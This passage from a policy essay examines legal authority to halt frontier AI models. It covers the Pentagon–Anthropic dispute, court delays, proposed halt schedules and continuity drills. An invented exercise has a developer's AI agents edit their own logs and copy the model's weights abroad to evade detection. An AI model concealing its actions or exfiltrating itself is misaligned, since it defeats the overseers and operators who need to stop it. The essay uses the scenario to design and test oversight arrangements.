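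How officials announce a halt could matter more than either claim. Lin found that the government had publicly called Anthropic a danger and taken away its right to compete for contracts, and that the two together entitled it to a fair procedure. She did not decide whether Anthropic had lost property.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

That case began as a contract dispute. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

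At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Three days later, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither post cited legal authority.

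No model stopped running in this case, and the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to keep using Claude. But officials acted quickly against one developer on national security grounds and left the courts to review that action later, so the case is the best available evidence on how such review works.

The government argued that Anthropic might disable or secretly alter its models if it disapproved of a military operation. AI models are opaque, so the Pentagon might not notice a hidden change, and it said it could not trust a supplier that had been so hostile. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and making a military operation fail. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably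 feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Lin had reached the opposite conclusion in August about a parallel designation under another law. The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo written after the two posts. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. It argued instead that new versions might contain hidden flaws, but the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic "we are very close here" in an email about the contract.

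Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. The question is still open because Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so. On motive, the public evidence supports Lin's view better than the government's. A fear of sabotage is hard to reconcile with an offer to keep doing business, or with Hegseth's threat, days earlier, to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon under the Defense Production Act.

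The Pentagon's fear is still relevant to halt authorities, because a general relying on a model will want to know whether a developer's duty officer can switch it off during an operation. An AI law should specify which military copies of a model a company can pause on its own, and require a backup for those copies.

### How long court relief took

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, five days after it received formal notice. It had 60 days to petition the Washington court, according to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The Washington dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the California dates come from Lin's order.

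| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Request for emergency relief | 9 March | 11 March |
| Ruling on that request | Granted 26 March, after 17 days | Refused 8 April, after 28 days |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August, 171 days after filing | For the Pentagon on 25 September, 200 days after filing |

Even in California, relief came 27 days after the posts. Fable's halt in June lasted 18 days, and the hospital crisis would be over in seven. The government also slowed the case by holding back its reasoning. Anthropic (2026) told the Washington court that it did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, so it had to ask for emergency relief before seeing the document.

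Much of the commercial damage came before any ruling. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

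Judges may also defer to officials more in the first weeks than later. When the Washington court refused emergency relief in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A developer fighting a halt would probably get a similar reception. An order that expires automatically therefore protects the company better than a right to appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act provides only the appeal and sets no deadline for the court.

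### Making the power harder to misuse

In *Lawfare*, an online legal journal, Frazier and Klaassen question who should hold the shutdown power, what it would shut off and when using it is justified. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. A halt may therefore be popular whether or not it is necessary, so voters are unlikely to punish an official for misusing the power. Rozenshtein made a related criticism of the June order. As Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises it, the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules on when to use it.

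When the administration halted Anthropic's models in June, it was already fighting the company in court. No public evidence shows that the order was retaliation, and officials had spent the spring discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. But the letter ordering the halt gave no specific reasons, so nobody could rule out retaliation.

A halt order should therefore state its legal basis, the danger, the evidence that officials can disclose and the milder measures they rejected. The supply-chain law required a finding that no less intrusive measure would work, but Lin found no sign of what other measures the Pentagon had considered. Officials should also list other companies' models with the same fault and explain why those can keep running. This would make it harder to single out a critic. Checking every rival could take days, so officials could provide the list after issuing the order.

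The law should forbid officials from making a restart depend on anything unrelated to the danger, such as contract terms or public statements. Anthropic's promise in June to give early access to its future models may have been good policy. But a company losing millions of dollars a day will agree to many demands, and officials who can extract concessions this way have a reason to prolong a halt.

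Courts also have to be able to hear the case. One of the supply-chain laws bars judicial review if the government limits what it discloses. An analysis in Lawfare argues that Anthropic had several ways around that clause, but litigating them would take time that a halted company doesn't have. An AI law should leave such a clause out and let judges read secret evidence in private.

Fredly reports in *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* that California's governor ordered officials in March to review federal supply-chain designations and keep buying from companies that had been designated improperly. Such orders offer some help, but a state can restore only its own purchases and cannot restart a model under a federal halt.

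Officials can also misuse the power by sparing a favoured company. Courts rarely review a decision not to act, so an official who refuses a request for a halt should have to give an auditor written reasons.

### What a developer should have to show

Requiring the developer to prove that a model is safe would amount to an indefinite halt, like the demand in June for safeguards that nobody could bypass. But if the government has to prove that the model is still dangerous, officials may have to release it because they could not examine it properly. A fairer rule would require the government to define the particular danger in its order, and the developer then to show that it has dealt with that danger. If officials discover a different problem during the halt, they would need to make a new finding.

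Independent testers should repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and report how often the changed model refuses harmless requests. The developer can pay for the work, but someone else should choose the testers. Their results will always leave some doubt. If *n* independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures, that means below 0.1 per cent. But if the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

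1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Attackers also invent methods that testers did not try, so the decision to restart should depend partly on how quickly the developer would notice a successful attack and cut off the attacker's account.

How long a fix takes depends on what has to change. A developer can often add an outside filter or remove a tool in days, and it can return to an earlier checkpoint if the fault appeared recently. Changing the model itself takes longer. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic said that it cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. A retrained model may have new faults, so testers need to examine the exact version that will go back into service. The developer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of that version's weights to detect any later change.

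The model should return in stages, as Fable did. The first stage could last perhaps two days and serve only known customers, without tools. The second could add agents under close monitoring, and the third could restore access for everyone else. Starting with hospitals and utilities would restore the most important services first, but would also expose them first if the fix failed. If the fallback model is working well enough for them, they could stay on it until the second stage.

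For the first 30 days after the restart, the developer should report every attempt to repeat the original attack, and any successful attempt should automatically pause the affected feature. These conditions should expire too, unless officials find a reason to renew them. Otherwise a three-day emergency could leave one company under permanent supervision that its competitors don't face.

Customers will press for an early restart, and some will have good reasons. The developer's rivals may press for a delay, since customers who switch may never return. Officials should hear from both but keep them out of the decision, and should treat a rival's test results as a lead to check, because the rival profits if they are true. Publishing the restart conditions on the first day would make lobbying less useful. It would also show attackers which fault to look for, so the most sensitive technical details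 should stay private.

### A sample schedule of 72 hours, ten days and longer

The schedule below combines these rules. The numbers are judgements, and legislators could reasonably choose others.

| Stage | Who decides | What they must show | If the limit is shorter | If the limit is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | One authorised official | A written finding with a plausible account of how the harm could happen | It may expire over a weekend, before anyone has read the logs | A single mistake costs $50 million more each day |
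| 10 more days | Three of the four offices, with a court hearing by day five and a ruling by day ten | What investigators have learned, and why milder measures would fail | There is too little time to test a fix or prepare for a hearing | The company waits longer for a neutral decision |
| Up to 30 days at a time | Three federal judges, by majority | That the original danger is probably still present, or that the developer has blocked the tests that would settle it | Judges and engineers spend their time on renewals | A needless halt lasts longer between reviews |

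The 24-hour pause suggested earlier requires only an alarm. The 72-hour order requires a written finding from the official, but it lasts through a weekend. A wrongful 72-hour order would cost $150 million, based on the earlier figure.

As with the 24-hour pause, the time limit should run from when someone confirms that the last copy is off. In the hospital case, if an official had signed the order at 22:00 on Thursday and the last copy had stopped at 04:00 on Saturday, the order would have lasted until 04:00 on Tuesday, well after the attackers were ready to strike. If the limit had run from the signature, the order would have ended at 22:00 on Sunday, eleven hours before they were ready. But officials could abuse this rule by never confirming the stop, so the order should also end no later than five days after the signature.

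The ten-day extension gives investigators about as long as American officials took to review the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The two courts took much longer, 17 and 28 days, to issue their first rulings on Anthropic, so the law has to set the deadline. Courts can work that quickly, since the temporary orders that federal judges issue without hearing the other side normally expire within 14 days. If the judge has not ruled by day ten, the halt should end, which gives the government a strong reason to produce its evidence early. A second judge should be on call so that a dangerous model does not restart because one judge is ill.

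Any shutdown or pause beyond 13 days should need approval from outside the executive branch. A regulator with technical staff would understand the evidence better than judges, but might not stay independent if the president could dismiss its members. Judges are harder to pressure, and they could appoint their own technical advisers. The court should choose the three judges by lot, because a company or an administration would otherwise try to pick its panel. In the Anthropic litigation, for example, Judge Lin is a Biden appointee, and the two judges who questioned the company's case in May are Trump appointees.

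Ackerman's rising majorities work badly on a panel of three judges. Suppose each judge independently votes to continue 90 per cent of needed halts and 20 per cent of needless ones. Under majority rule, the panel would continue 97 per cent of needed halts and 10 per cent of needless ones. If all three judges had to agree, the panel would continue under 1 per cent of needless halts, but would also end more than a quarter of needed ones. It seems better to keep majority rule and ask for stronger evidence at each renewal.

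In the June halt, Fable and Mythos were offline by about 10 p.m. on 12 June. Under this schedule, the first order would have expired on 15 June and the extension on 25 June, one day before the government allowed Mythos a partial return. By then, a judge would have seen the evidence that the government has still not published.

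## Testing the arrangements with a seven-day exercise

A halt authority might go years without giving an order, and its arrangements would get worse in the meantime. Duty officers change jobs, digital keys expire, and engineers move a model to a new cloud company without telling the government. Suppose 3 per cent of the entries on a contact list go out of date each month. If a halt depends on four of those contacts, the chance that all four are still right after a year is

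0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23.

Checking the list every three months would keep that chance at 69 per cent or better. Agencies also lose people who know how things work. GAO reports that FEMA officials believe the agency has lost experienced staff and institutional knowledge through recent departures. When a power goes unused, nobody notices these losses in daily work, but a drill can reveal them.

### Exercises that agencies graded themselves

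Every US executive department and agency must take part in the yearly Eagle Horizon Continuity Preparedness Exercise. The May 2018 scenario was a hurricane passing directly over Washington. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, would have a central role in such a disaster because it finds premises and equipment for the rest of the executive branch.

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Office of Mission Assurance 2018 Eagle Horizon Exercise Results* (2020) reports that the agency was badly prepared. Its continuity plan dated from February 2012 and followed rules that the government had since updated twice. Its Washington regional office had no designated alternate site. Officials said that real events and other priorities had kept them from updating the plan.

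Evaluators trained by FEMA scored the agency's performance. Managers then raised the ratings on all six criteria in the form sent to FEMA, and on 33 of the 56 in the internal report to the agency's deputy head. The inspectors found nothing in the exercise records to support the changes, and they investigated only because of an anonymous complaint. A halt authority's managers would face the same temptation, since a bad score embarrasses them immediately and the real emergency may come after they have left.

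In 2005, Congress's auditors at GAO had already seen the risk in self-reporting, noting that FEMA did not plan to verify the readiness information agencies would enter in a new online system. GAO's *Selected Agencies Tested Various Capabilities during 2006 Governmentwide Exercise* found that agencies could not substantiate many of the activities they reported, partly because FEMA had not told them to keep records of each one. According to Legis1, the government does not publish the results of its large national-level exercises, so outsiders can't tell whether the same faults recur.

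### Crimson Contagion and the banks

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US health department (HHS) rehearsed a flu pandemic with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concluded that the policies putting HHS in charge were insufficient and often conflicted with one another. HHS had no way to assign tasks to other departments. HHS and FEMA tracked events in different software and both briefed the White House, which left people unsure whose briefings were official. Participants were also unsure how to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which officials might one day try to use against an AI developer.

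The report is dated January 2020. In March, during a real pandemic, FEMA replaced HHS as the lead agency. The exercise had identified the right problem, but officials had not fixed it in time. HHS released the report that September in response to a freedom-of-information request.

Banks have found similar confusion. In November 2013 about 220 people from British banks, market operators and public authorities worked through Waking Shark II, a simulated three-day cyberattack. The organisers recommended that a single industry body coordinate communications, and they reminded banks with two regulators to tell both about an attack.

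As Hurricane Sandy approached in October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange planned to close its floor and trade electronically, but many firms had not tested the plan and did not want to rely on it. Partly for that reason, the whole US stock market closed for two days. In 2014 the SEC adopted a rule that requires exchanges to test their backup plans at least once a year with the member firms they would need. A similar rule for AI halts could bring hospitals and cloud companies into the exercise, which they might otherwise skip.

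### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

RAND ran its two-hour exercise on rogue AI agents four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 players across the four runs included 17 current or former government officials. Players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

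In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest ones, but didn't know which those were or how to coordinate with the companies that owned them. Some thought the machines would need built-in physical switches. The players also wanted backups for finance, food and health care. Isolating suspect data centres appealed to them partly because it made sense whoever was behind the attack, so they didn't have to wait for an investigation.

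*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded a fictional model, FlowGPT, that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis, so the players spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Acting against the developer meant admitting that their government had backed the wrong company, which would probably delay a real decision too.

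An exercise in Washington in April 2025 began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

Interest in such exercises is growing. Girven counts 52 sessions of RAND's series, covering nine scenarios, in about a year. The sessions are good at showing what senior people would want to know in a crisis. But they are discussions, so nobody has to find an engineer's phone number or switch off a server. The RAND and European scenarios described here also involved a real threat rather than a false alarm, so players could practise avoiding a missed halt but not a wrongful one.

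### The drills in the British amendment

In the UK Parliament, Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) called for regulations requiring data centres to hold regular emergency exercises, so that a shutdown order "can be received safely and implemented". Operators would also have needed secure channels to the minister, and failing to meet the requirements would have been a crime.

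The text did not specify how often to hold the exercises or who would observe them. It also put the duty on data centre operators, so a drill could go perfectly without anyone testing whether the minister's office could produce an order or whether a hospital could manage without the model. A separate clause, recorded in Hansard for the Commons debate of 16 June, would have partly filled the gap by requiring operators of essential services to test their own systems and show regulators the results on request.

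A minister's resignation would matter less in Britain than in the United States. In British law, "Secretary of State" generally means any minister who holds that title, so another could sign.

Ministers rejected the kill switch and then proposed their own amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment is meant to help them learn how AI security incidents happen. Regular drills could teach them some of this before an incident.

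### An invented week without a Secretary

The following exercise is invented. A developer uses a model's agents to manage its own computers. A cloud company runs the same model for a network of 40 hospitals, where the model reads patients' records and prepares medication orders.

At noon on Friday the Secretary of Homeland Security resigns, and the deputy secretary's post is already vacant. At 18:00 a monitoring system shows that the developer's internal agents have edited their own logs and are sending large files abroad. The developer's managers suspect a badly configured backup job and don't want to stop a model that hospitals use. They phone CISA at 20:00 and reach its director twenty minutes later. CISA thinks the agents are out of control, but the Commerce Department finds the managers' explanation more convincing.

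The organisers know that CISA is right, but the players don't. The files are the model's weights, and the agents need another 66 hours of running time after the alert to finish copying them. If nobody interrupts them, they will finish at noon on Monday.

The players go through the week twice, first under the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced and then under an alternative law that lists deputies by title for the same four offices. Under the alternative, any one office can order a 24-hour pause and then, with a written finding, extend it by 72 hours, but a longer halt needs three offices. Officials must use the mildest action that would work, and every order expires on a fixed date.

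| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | Alternative law |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | CISA's director wants a halt, but only the Secretary can order one | At 21:00 CISA's director orders a pause that cuts off the model's tools and network access but lets it answer questions; the developer complies by 21:40 |
| Saturday | Lawyers and the White House take until 17:00 to agree on an acting Secretary | The cloud company has an outdated key for checking orders and complies only at 00:30; inspectors confirm the stop at 01:00; 28 hospitals switch to paper; the official standing in for the Secretary signs a 72-hour order |
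| Sunday | The acting Secretary hears both agencies, can't reach the intelligence director and asks for proof that an incident has occurred | At 16:00 engineers get an older model working in the 28 hospitals |
| Monday | The agents finish copying at noon; at 20:00 the acting Secretary orders a full shutdown, and the developer's servers stop by 22:00 | Noon passes with the copy incomplete; investigators still can't tell what the files were |
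| Tuesday | The cloud company stops its copy at 06:00 and all 40 hospitals switch to paper; inspectors confirm the stop at 08:00; the developer asks for reconsideration at 14:00 | Two offices vote to extend the pause, Commerce votes against, and the intelligence director wants another day |
| Wednesday | The hospitals ask for an exception, but nobody has prepared one | The order expires at 01:00, and the agents get their tools back and resume copying |
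| Thursday | Investigators find the copy abroad, beyond the order's reach | At 10:00 investigators see the agents editing logs again, and CISA orders a new pause on the new evidence |
| Friday | The hospitals are still on paper, the developer has had no answer, and the order has no end date | Three offices agree to a longer halt; the hospitals are using the older model; the copy abroad is incomplete |

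### Where the Act stalled

Under the Act, 72 hours pass between the developer's call and the signature, and officials spend 21 of them deciding who can sign. The Department of Homeland Security has had this problem before. When its Secretary resigned in April 2019, the White House passed over the official next in line. In August 2020, Congress's auditors concluded that two successive acting secretaries had served under an invalid order of succession, and federal judges later ruled against some of the second's decisions. A standing delegation of signing authority to CISA's director could have saved most of the 21 hours.

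The acting Secretary spends the other 51 hours consulting and seeking proof. Editing the logs probably counts as concealment under the Act. But a faulty backup job might also produce strange logs, and the company's explanation remains plausible for days. The acting Secretary could legally overrule Commerce on Saturday evening, but someone new to the job may well be reluctant.

The full shutdown is partly the players' own mistake, since the Act would allow a narrower order. The U.S. House text also requires the Secretary to consider, when writing the rules, whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it does not directly require hospitals to have a fallback or companies to test their ability to stop a model. CISA would check that ability only after a real order. The Secretary could perhaps add drills by rule, but putting them in the bill would be safer.

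### Where the alternative failed

The alternative law stops the copying on Friday night but still fails in two serious ways. The hospitals' system can't read records or prepare orders without the tools, though cutting them off seems mild to officials. The older model passed a test in the spring, but 28 of the hospitals have since switched to records software that it can't connect to. Staff at those hospitals work on paper for nearly 40 hours, and some patients may get the wrong medicine or get it late.

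A quarterly drill with the hospitals would probably have found the fault. Drills also carry some risk for patients, so hospitals would do better to switch one ward at a time, on a quiet day with extra staff.

The other failure occurs when the order expires while the offices are split, which lets the agents run for another 33 hours. By Thursday they have had about 37 of the 66 hours they need to finish the copy. If investigators had noticed the edited logs a day and a half later, the copy would have been complete.

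Counting only definite answers would have avoided this, since two were in favour and one against, but it would penalise an official who honestly needs another day to read the intelligence. Removing the expiry date would bring back the Act's problem of an order with no end. A better remedy is to restart in stages. If the agents had first run on isolated machines, investigators could have seen them edit the logs without giving the agents a connection abroad.

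The outdated key also causes a delay of about three hours. This does little harm this time, but it could matter much more if the copying were nearly finished. A test message to the cloud company would have revealed the outdated key in minutes.

The comparison depends heavily on invented times. If the copying had needed 80 hours, the Act would have stopped it too, because the developer's servers shut down after 76. The result also depends on CISA being right. If Commerce had been right, the Act would have taken a sound model away from 40 hospitals for at least 84 hours, and the alternative would have moved 28 of them to paper unnecessarily. The organisers should prepare both versions and choose one by lot, without telling the players which. Otherwise, officials will learn that halting is always the right answer in an exercise.

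### Four measures for an auditor

| Measure | AI Kill Switch Act | Alternative law |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the developer's call to reaching a lawful decision-maker | 21 hours | 20 minutes |
| Time from the first order to a verified stop | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| Hospitals with a working fallback when their service stopped | 0 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Wrongful halts per year | Needs false-alarm runs | Needs false-alarm runs |

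An auditor can measure how long it takes to reach a decision-maker by making unannounced calls at random hours, including on holidays. The slowest calls matter more than the average, because an emergency may come when decision-makers are hardest to reach. The test also needs many calls, because even if someone answers all of 20 calls within an hour, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in seven.

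To measure the time to a verified stop, the auditor should have each company switch off a real model copy that is serving no customers. The clock should run from the signature until an outsider confirms that the copy is off. Testing only on the developer's own servers would understate the time, since the cloud company was the slowest in this exercise.

The share of customers with a working fallback can be misleading if every customer counts equally. A developer that supplies 999 shops and one hospital network could report 99.9 per cent even if the hospitals had no fallback. Auditors should therefore count hospitals, utilities and other critical users separately. They should count a fallback as working only if the customer has recently done real work with it.

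Wrongful halts are the hardest to measure because real orders will be rare. If an authority orders none in three years, its true rate could still be about one a year. Drills can add some evidence. Suppose officials order a halt in four of 20 false-alarm exercises, and about nine serious false alarms reach them each year. They would then order about

0.2 × 9 = 1.8

wrongful halts a year. The real figure may be lower, since officials may halt more readily when no company is losing money. Auditors should publish missed halts from the exercises beside this number, because an authority that never halts anything would have a perfect record on wrongful halts.

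Federal evaluators have a 66-page checklist, the *Continuity Evaluation Tool*. They can use it to find an outdated plan like the GSA's, but only a timed test will show whether anyone answers the phone. Scorers should not work for the managers they score, and they should send their original scores to the auditor and the managers at the same time.

Publishing the totals would put some pressure on slow agencies and companies. The Kill Switch bill would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information requests, which makes sense for phone numbers and security flaws but not for response times. If an agency or company misses a target, the auditor should repeat that part of the drill within a month. The GSA drafted a plan to correct its faults after the 2018 exercise but never completed it.
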